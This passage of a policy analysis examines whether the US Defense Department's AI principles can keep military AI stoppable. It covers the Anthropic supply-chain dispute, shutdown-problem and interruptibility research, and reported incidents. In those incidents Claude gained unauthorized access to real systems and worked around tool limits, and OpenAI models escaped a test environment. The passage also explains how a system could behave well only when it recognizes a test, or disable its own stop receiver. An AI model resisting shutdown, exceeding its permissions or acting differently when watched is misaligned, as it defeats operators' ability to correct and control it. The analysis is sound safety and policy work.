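mistakes in the first month, compared with 2,000 if the Air Force waits. The two are equal when p is about 3.4 percent. Below that, the Air Force should field the new version immediately, and above it, the Air Force should test first.

Hegseth's claim may therefore be true of only some systems. It is most convincing for office tools, whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. For software that picks out targets, one kind of mistake can be far worse than the others, and even a small chance of a hidden fault justifies a delay. The department needs test results and service records to estimate that chance, and these are the data a hurried program is least likely to collect.

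Defense One also objected that under "any lawful use," AI has to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher standard of "meaningful human control." But the strategy did not rescind the older preference for human control, so commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. The looser wording of Directive 3000.09 makes differing interpretations more likely.

### Who decides whether a model is reliable enough?

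The department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, centered on this question. In July 2025 the department awarded AI contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

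The restriction on surveillance was partly about rights, because Anthropic thought existing law did not account for what AI could do. The restriction on autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes."

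Anthropic was telling a customer that autonomous weapons lay outside Claude's domain of use, to borrow a term from the Defense Innovation Board, which had consulted Amodei in 2019. The company's usage policy covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready." Contracts that allow any lawful use remove this kind of warning, unless the supplier provides it in another document.

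The department mostly answered with an argument about authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later argued that the military could not let one company set its rules.

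#### The arguments on each side

The department has a strong case that a supplier should not control operations. Voters can hold a government, but not a company, accountable for military operations. Anthropic also could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it could not judge a particular mission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. An operator with 10 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. Thayer (2026) made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* about the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

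The department could add that its own rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons already cover reliability, so a limit in the contract might be redundant. This is probably the best argument for "any lawful use." But it relies on a directive that the president has ordered the department to rewrite and on a test office that Hegseth has cut.

Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" does not mean "reliable." A commander might lawfully use a weapon that works 99 percent of the time against tanks in an empty desert, but the same weapon might be a poor choice near a town. A model's maker has also seen it fail in many more settings than any single customer has, and the Air Force told GAO that it lacked this kind of information.

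The department should make the final decision, but it should want to hear the supplier's reasons first. The "reliable" principle offers a way to settle such a disagreement, which is to define one use, such as choosing which vehicles to attack in open country, and test Claude on it several thousand times. Neither side seems to have published results of such a test. An independent test office would be a better judge than either side, because the department wanted the capability and Anthropic had a public position on AI safety to defend.

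#### What the courts have decided

Anthropic did not give way, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk," a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The formal designations that followed relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so two courts heard the case.

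On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and violated the statute behind one of the designations. She also wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI suppliers.

Her order includes facts relevant to "governable." Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the company had submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and its contractors therefore control whether a deployed model is shut down. The government version of Claude has a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The monitor can help detect unintended behavior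 only if someone on the government's side reads the scores.

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

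On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it.

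Anthropic cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason to limit what the department did with the model, and the department cited it as a reason to exclude the company. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every large language model is unpredictable, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability is a reason for caution, it applies equally to the models the department kept buying.

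Both courts ruled on the Constitution, the statutes and the procedures that officials had to follow, and neither had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The 2020 principles gave neither side a legal claim.

#### Contracts with other companies

Toh and Mullins write that the department's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. They also report that the military is relying more broadly on OpenAI, and that it was unclear in late October whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

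The department's attempt to remove Claude tested disengagement in practice. On 5 March its chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. Toh and Mullins describe the military as still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, though the press reports they cite on this point date from March. An operator may be able to stop one Claude-based tool in seconds, but the department allowed itself six months to stop using all of them because people had come to depend on the model and needed a replacement.

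## Would a power to deactivate work on a system that resists it?

It would probably work on most of the AI that the Defense Department uses today. A program that labels trucks has no means of resisting, and the most capable current models seem too limited to resist for long. But the deactivation clause does nothing in itself to make a system accept a stop command. The power to "disengage or deactivate" is useful only if four things are true:

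- The unintended behavior is visible.
- A person or a monitor notices it in time.
- The stop command reaches the system.
- The system does nothing to prevent the stop.

Slow operators, false alarms and jamming can defeat the clause even when a system is merely faulty. If each condition held in 95 percent of incidents, and the failures were independent, the clause would work in

0.95^4 = 0.81

or 81 percent of them. Independence is a fair assumption for a drone with a broken camera, since the camera has no effect on the radio. It is a poor assumption for loss of control in the sense of a system that acts against correction. There, the software that misbehaves may also be the software that reports on its own condition and carries out the stop command.

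### Is unintended behavior visible?

Sometimes it goes unnoticed even when a complete record exists. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company began looking after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

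Anthropic's earlier search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

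The January behavior therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had a record of it the whole time. A system's behavior can go unnoticed without any concealment if nobody reads the logs. By August, deactivating the system would not have helped because the test had ended long before.

People also disagreed about whether the failure came from a misconfiguration or from misaligned goals. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then backed away from the letter. An operator can stop a system without knowing which explanation is right, but an engineer has to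 know in order to repair it, because correcting a network setting would not fix a misaligned goal.

Deliberate concealment would be harder to deal with. Some current models can tell when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Imagine drone software that ignores stop commands in service but obeys them whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests, the chance that it passes 300 of them is

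0.99^300 = 0.05

so the testers will almost certainly catch it. If it recognizes 99.9 percent, the chance is

0.999^300 = 0.74

and it will probably pass. What matters is how many tests the system mistakes for real use, so a few unannounced stops during ordinary missions may reveal more than hundreds on a test range.

### Why would a system prevent a stop?

In a 1951 radio talk, before the field of AI existed, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two views of whether this would work. One is that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The other, which the paper credits to the researcher Steve Omohundro, is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist, because even a robot indifferent to its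 own survival has to survive to finish its task. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

The second view is correct about a machine that plans ahead and pursues only its task. Suppose a supply drone scores 10 points for each delivery and 0 if an operator halts it, which happens on 20 percent of missions. Its average score is 8. If it can switch off its own receiver by losing 0.1 points, it will score 9.9, so a good enough planner will do so. This requires software that can plan, which the disobedient drones in the earlier case did not do. The argument does not apply to the many military programs that do no planning.

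A 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues named this the shutdown problem. They looked for a way to change a system's goal so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. The method they studied makes the system indifferent to the switch by adjusting its goal to make up for whatever it would lose by being shut down.

In the example, engineers would give the drone 10 points whether it delivers its cargo or an operator halts it. Leaving the receiver on is now worth 10 points and switching it off is worth 9.9, so the drone leaves it on. But the drone has no incentive to maintain the receiver. If the receiver fails and repairing it would lower the score by 0.1, the drone will fly on without it. And if the engineers set the compensation too high, such as at 11 points, the drone scores more by provoking its operator into halting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues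 describe the best result of this method as a robot with no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

*Outdated*, a notebook on interrupting two kinds of learning algorithm, notes that Soares and his colleagues found their own approaches to the problem insufficient, and quotes them as calling such models "toy models" for studying bad incentives. They did not expect anyone to install the result in a physical machine. Their paper is therefore good evidence that the incentive exists in principle, but it does not show how often real systems have it.

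### Can a system learn to accept interruptions?

Some systems can be built not to resist deactivation, under conditions that are easier to meet in a proof than in the field. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), the paper behind the Defense Innovation Board's request for safe interruptibility, is about what a system learns from interruptions during training.

In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to avoid the interruptions by staying indoors, even though the outdoor job is more important.

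Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. The paper compares two, which both estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring:

- Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available at the next step.
- Sarsa updates its estimate using the action that the robot actually takes at the next step.

When a person shuts the robot down, the action it takes is to stop. Sarsa includes this in its estimate for going outside, which falls to about 0.5. Q-learning leaves it out, and its estimate stays near 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also found a simple repair for Sarsa, which is to update the estimate with an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

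They also proved that even an idealized learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, can accept repeated interruptions in any world that follows fixed, computable rules. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine must resist interruption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) called the paper a "new angle of attack" on *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction.

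The result for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa needs several assumptions:

- The engineers have given the system the correct reward. A drone that pursues the wrong goal falls outside the proof, though it is the one people most need to stop.
- The system can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A drone that has crashed cannot.
- The system keeps trying every action in every situation.
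- The stop command sometimes fails, at least early on.

The last assumption is the strangest. If every interruption succeeded, the system might never find out what lies beyond the point where people interrupt it, and so might never learn the task. The proof therefore allows a stop command to fail, with a probability that shrinks toward zero. Under one schedule in the paper, the probability is

c / √n

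where n is the number of times the system has been in that situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the command fails 10 percent of the time after 100 visits and 1 percent after 10,000. A smaller constant makes failures rarer but slows the learning.

No commander would accept a switch that fails one time in ten. Engineers could let the drone learn in simulation, where a failed stop does no harm, and then freeze the model. A frozen model cannot learn to avoid interruptions once in service, which is a strong argument for the kind of system the board thought testers could partly verify. But it can still act on whatever it learned about interruptions in training.

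Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to *policy search*, a family of methods that adjust a system's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This gap is large because the procedure that produced the disobedient drones, copying each variant in proportion to the missions it completed, is a simple form of policy search. Developers also generally use policy search when they train large language models by trial and error.

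### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the machine's goal. Their robot is designed to do what its operator wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the operator, propose the action and wait for the operator to allow it or press the off switch, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Let U be the value of the action to the operator. If the operator always judges correctly, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

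E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first part is the value of letting the operator block the action whenever it is bad. The second is the value of acting on the average estimate, or of doing nothing if that estimate is negative. The difference is never below zero, so the robot never gains by disabling the switch.

Suppose the supply drone finds a shortcut. By its estimate, there is a 0.6 chance that the shortcut is worth +10 to the operator and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because it would reveal the position of hidden troops. The drone can compare:

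- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the operator is better by 4. The drone keeps its off switch working without any rule requiring it to, because the operator has information the drone lacks.

The advantage shrinks if the operator makes mistakes. If the operator wrongly blocks good shortcuts and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate, e, then deferring is worth

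0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This equals 2 when e is 0.4, so the advantage disappears if the operator errs 40 percent of the time. Few trained operators are that bad. But the limit falls as the drone becomes more confident:

| Drone's estimate that the shortcut is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Operator error rate that removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
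| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the drone has a reason to defer only while it estimates that the operator is less likely than the drone to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

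Of the operator's two kinds of mistake, only blocking good shortcuts gives the drone a reason to bypass the operator. If the operator approves every bad shortcut but never blocks a good one, the drone's payoff is 2, the same as if it had acted alone. At 99 percent confidence, an enemy who could fake the stop command on just over 1 percent of missions would give the drone a reason to ignore the command altogether. Securing the stop command against forgery therefore protects the drone and preserves its incentive to obey.

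The paper also derives a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve. The advantage of deferring is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's beliefs about U, and μ is its average estimate of U. S measures how much more likely the operator is to allow an action as the action's value rises, and C is the chance that the operator overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if interruptions were random. If S is zero, meaning the operator's decisions are unrelated to whether the action is good, the robot never has a reason to wait.

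#### Objections to the game

The drone's estimates have to be about right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the model so that chance first decides how good the action is, using odds that both players know. A real drone has only the odds that its engineers gave it or that it learned. Suppose its software gives the shortcut a 99 percent chance of being good when the true figure is 60 percent, and its operator errs 5 percent of the time. The drone will calculate that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4. The overconfident drone will therefore bypass its operator, although acting is really worth 2 and deferring 5.5.

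Engineers could make the software more willing to defer by making it less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants does its job less well. They also found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A tool for planning campaigns has far more options than a drone choosing between two routes, so it would lose more performance for the same willingness to defer.

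The game also covers a single decision in which the operator is the robot's only source of information about U. Military systems usually have many sources, and the paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

Engineers do not generally build today's language models as players of this game. A model may act as if it were unsure what its user wants, but it has no explicit estimate of U that a tester could inspect. The game shows that a machine can have a good reason to accept an off switch, but a buyer would still need evidence that a particular machine has such a reason.

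### How do current models behave?

AI models sometimes get around restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data it was not supposed to have, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. The company said the effects were minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents.

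Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. This is close to Russell's point about the coffee, because a model can treat a restriction as an obstacle without any wish to survive, and a stop command is also a restriction. But a model that evades a limit on its web tool might still obey a direct order to stop, so these cases are only indirect evidence about the deactivation clause. More direct evidence comes from controlled experiments in which some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

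The report gives some support to the "reliable" principle. Anthropic thought it might have avoided some of the failures if the tasks had clearly stated their targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network, which amounts to a well-defined use. It added that ambiguous tasks come up every day in ordinary work. While it checked its security and monitoring, Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a measure that works whether or not Claude cooperates.

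In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

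This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. That is a problem for anyone who relies on unintended behavior being visible.

Other work by METR also suggests that the main protection is AI systems' limited ability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that the agents could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, in which agents run outside their developer's control, but could not make it very robust. In June, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside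 and concluded that current models would find the monitoring very hard to disable or fool.

### Is the clause good enough for military systems?

The best defense of the clause is that people can stop most military AI from outside, whatever the software does:

| System | How it could interfere with a stop | What could stop it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Truck-finder | It has no way to, because it only labels images | An analyst who ignores the labels |
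| Supply drone | Its software could ignore the command | A separate receiver that cuts the motor and opens a parachute, or an empty fuel tank |
| Office agent | It could treat the stop as an obstacle to its task | An administrator who cancels its accounts |
| Cyber tool | It could use its access to the network to keep itself running | A physical disconnection that the tool cannot reverse |

Systems with narrow tasks are also less likely to resist deactivation. A drone trained only to fly between two bases is unlikely to learn that it has an off switch, let alone how to disable it. Most of the department's 378 reported AI uses are probably closer to the truck-finder than to an agent with wide access to a network, although there seems to be no public breakdown. For such systems, deactivation is much more likely to fail because of a slow operator or a jammed radio than because of resistance.

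Those who see a gap in the principles can accept all this and still object that neither one requires an external cut-off. A drone satisfies the wording of the deactivation clause whether its stop command passes through a separate receiver or through the same software that plans its route. A few more words could require a means of deactivation that the system cannot influence. That requirement would be easy to meet for a drone but hard for a cyber tool, which needs broad access to do its job.

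External cut-offs can fail as well. The test environment that OpenAI's models broke out of was a barrier between them and the outside world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that switching off an advanced AI "may be no easier than, say, beating AlphaGo at Go," referring to the program that had beaten a human champion at the board game. The comparison seems too pessimistic for a machine that somebody can unplug, since a Go player has no equivalent way to end the game. It fits better for software that can copy itself to computers its operators do not know about.

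The count of systems may also be the wrong measure. If 377 of the 378 uses could not resist, the remaining one might still account for most of the danger, particularly if it were an agent that could act on the department's networks. Outsiders cannot tell whether any such system exists. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of this information about their own systems, but the department seems not to have.

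The argument that AI systems are too limited to resist deactivation is the one most likely to go out of date. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible." In August 2026, Anthropic called the risk low. The two reports covered different models and may have used the words somewhat differently, so the change is weak evidence of a trend.

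METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is stronger evidence that the margin is shrinking. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. If the department meets Pete Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new commercial models, it may use a model for months before anyone outside the company has judged whether that model is still too limited to resist a stop command.

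## Did later official texts go beyond accidents?

Only a few later official texts went beyond accidents. NATO and dozens of governments borrowed the deactivation clause and also described the danger as malfunction, but they made deactivation an example instead of a requirement. Congress has since told the Defense Department to study whether people will be able to override much more advanced AI. The clearest description of AI that resists correction is in a proposed House amendment from June 2026, which is not law.

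### How NATO and other states reworded the clause

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for military AI in 2021. The United States then developed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Governments unveiled it at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and began endorsing its final form that November. Both texts follow the 2020 principles closely, so the differences are easy to see.

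| | Defense Department, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Declaration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must define | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| What the tests cover | "safety, security, and effectiveness" | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| The testing duty | "testing and assurance" | The same, including certification | "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" |
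| How people respond to unintended behavior | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | "respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |
| Force of the wording | "will" | "will" | "should" |

NATO reversed one of the department's edits by putting "robustness" back into the reliability principle. It also added "appropriate human-machine interaction" to governability. But the words "such as" weaken the deactivation clause, because they make deactivation only an example of the steps a system could allow. An ally could satisfy NATO's version with a supply drone that can only slow down and circle when it misbehaves.

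The Declaration is weaker still. It asks states for "appropriate safeguards," such as the ability to respond to unintended behavior, for example by deactivating the system. Both the ability to respond and deactivation are therefore only examples. A state could count retraining the drone's software a month later as its response. The American description of the Declaration was firmer than its text, and included making high-consequence applications "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior."

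There is a good argument for the looser wording. Operators cannot stop some systems safely, or at all, so it would be wrong to require an off switch on every system. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that safeguards should be stricter where failure would be more serious. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration. But the Declaration could have made deactivation the normal rule and asked states to justify exceptions.

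The Declaration also added useful recommendations that states train users to resist automation bias and that senior officials oversee high-consequence applications. For systems that keep learning, it recommends processes such as monitoring to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded," a phrase that also appears in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The number soon rose to 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The Declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, so each state decides how much to tell outsiders about its off switches.

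#### What kind of danger they describe

The Declaration's key phrase, "risks of failures," presents unintended behavior as a malfunction. Steene and Jenks illustrate the safeguard with AI that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, because the AI "can react much faster" than a person. Their example involves speed as well as malfunction, but not a system that tries to prevent its own destruction.

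The self-destruct system in the example normally has a safeguard that the Declaration's rule does not ask for. Engineers keep it separate from the rocket's guidance, so a fault in the guidance cannot disable it. This kind of external cut-off would also work on a system that resists being shut down.

The later texts discuss escalation less than the Defense Innovation Board did. A US fact sheet on the Declaration suggested that AI would give leaders better information faster, which "could help avoid unintended escalation," whereas the board had worried that AI would cause it.

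NATO's 2021 text also treats unintended behavior as malfunction, and warns that enemies could exploit "defects or limitations" in allied AI. NATO revised its strategy in 2024, after generative AI had spread, and kept the six principles. The revision distinguishes narrow AI from frontier models that can do many complex tasks, and calls safety concerns about emerging AI "significant, particularly for military use." It does not describe a system that escapes control, either by acting too fast or by resisting correction. It also does not explain how a model with many purposes can have the "well-defined use cases" that the reliability principle requires.

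#### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in March 2021, between the 2020 principles and NATO's version. Congress had created the commission, and Eric Schmidt chaired it while he was leading the Defense Innovation Board's work or soon after. Eric Horvitz, a member of the commission, co-wrote the *Key Considerations*, which set out the commission's engineering advice.

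The commission wanted engineers to build systems that limit the damage when one part fails and that monitor their own components for anomalies. It thereby added a practical method to the principles' deactivation clause, and it treated the danger as malfunction. To address escalation, it recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Neither recommendation depends on an AI resisting its operators, although limiting the damage from one part would also help against an AI that did.

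### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed in October 2024, came closer to addressing dangerous conduct by the AI itself. It directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test leading models for several abilities, including whether they could carry out malicious behavior autonomously. A model could do this without malfunctioning. But testing whether a model can attack a network on its own does not show whether it would stop when told to.

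A framework issued with the memorandum set rules for agencies' own use of AI. One rule prohibited removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It mainly concerns speed and escalation, and would be needed even if the software always worked as instructed.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Because the framework depended on the Biden memorandum, it has probably lost its authority too. Small Wars Journal describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

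Besides addressing speed, the new memorandum calls for "controllable" AI and orders the department to review Directive 3000.09 every year. One purpose of the review is the adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

This phrase probably refers to suppliers, although taken literally it describes AI that might disobey. Trump signed the memorandum about three months after the department's break with Anthropic, and it also restricts companies from disabling critical systems. If the phrase does refer to suppliers, the main worry is that a company will interfere with a commander's AI, and the AI's own conduct is secondary. Under the literal reading, a tester could check whether an agent follows its commander's order to stop and ignores the same order from an intruder.

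### What Congress required in the 2026 defense act

Congress gave its most direct order to prepare for AI beyond today's systems in the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 required the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The department's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee.

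AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including any that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- forecast which technologies might lead there, and how soon;
- assess how adversaries might develop and use such AI, and plan defenses against it;
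- study how advanced AI in the department's networks would affect commanders;
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with technical and ethical guardrails.

The act does not define artificial general intelligence. According to Lawfare, the term usually means AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thought.

The strategy must assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or operational controls. This wording bears most directly on loss of control. It goes further than the deactivation clause in one respect, because that clause rests on the assumption that the department can have a working off switch, while section 1535 requires the committee to investigate whether it can. But the wording doesn't specify why an override might fail. The committee could therefore comply by discussing only slow operators and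 jammed radios, without considering an AI that acts against correction, such as an agent that hides from its administrator.

Other wording makes the duty easier to meet. The guardrails must maintain human decision-making only "to the extent practical." The assessment of overrides is part of a study of effects on commanders, who may care more about keeping authority over a mission than about whether software can prevent a stop command from working.

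The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version made public. Its legal basis expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own, and its members are some of the busiest people in the department. As of 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that the department had set up the committee, though the act does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the department's plans.

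Section 1533 may matter more for systems already in use. It requires a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the assessment must cover compliance with the department's ethical AI principles. A secretary could still rewrite the principles, but officials could not simply waive the statutory requirement to assess models against them.

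The framework is due in June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. A chatbot for travel forms would easily qualify, while a cyber agent with broad network access and 40 operators would not. The user threshold is therefore a poor way to find software that could resist being switched off.

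### Proposals for 2027

The defense act for fiscal year 2027 could go further. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The final text may differ from both.

The House committee's version would require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year. It would require procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. The deactivation clause does not specify who must stop a system, so identifying that person would be an improvement, though it would not ensure that the system stops when ordered to.

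The Senate Armed Services Committee would put the review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. These reports would help with every kind of loss of control, since an office that reads about another unit's agent disobeying instructions can check its own agents for the same behavior. The committee would also require security standards for AI agents and a department-wide system for deploying them "at scale and speed."

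In a small step toward openness, the House has adopted an amendment to publish unclassified summaries of the department's regular reports on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*.

#### An amendment about systems that resist shutdown

Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina submitted the most explicit proposal in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026) would require the department to review its risks from advanced AI, including loss of control over systems that "resist shutdown or evade oversight, and cannot be reliably contained or terminated." This plainly refers to AI acting against correction. It also includes the idea of reliability that Danny Hillis asked for in 2019, which was missing from every version of the deactivation clause.

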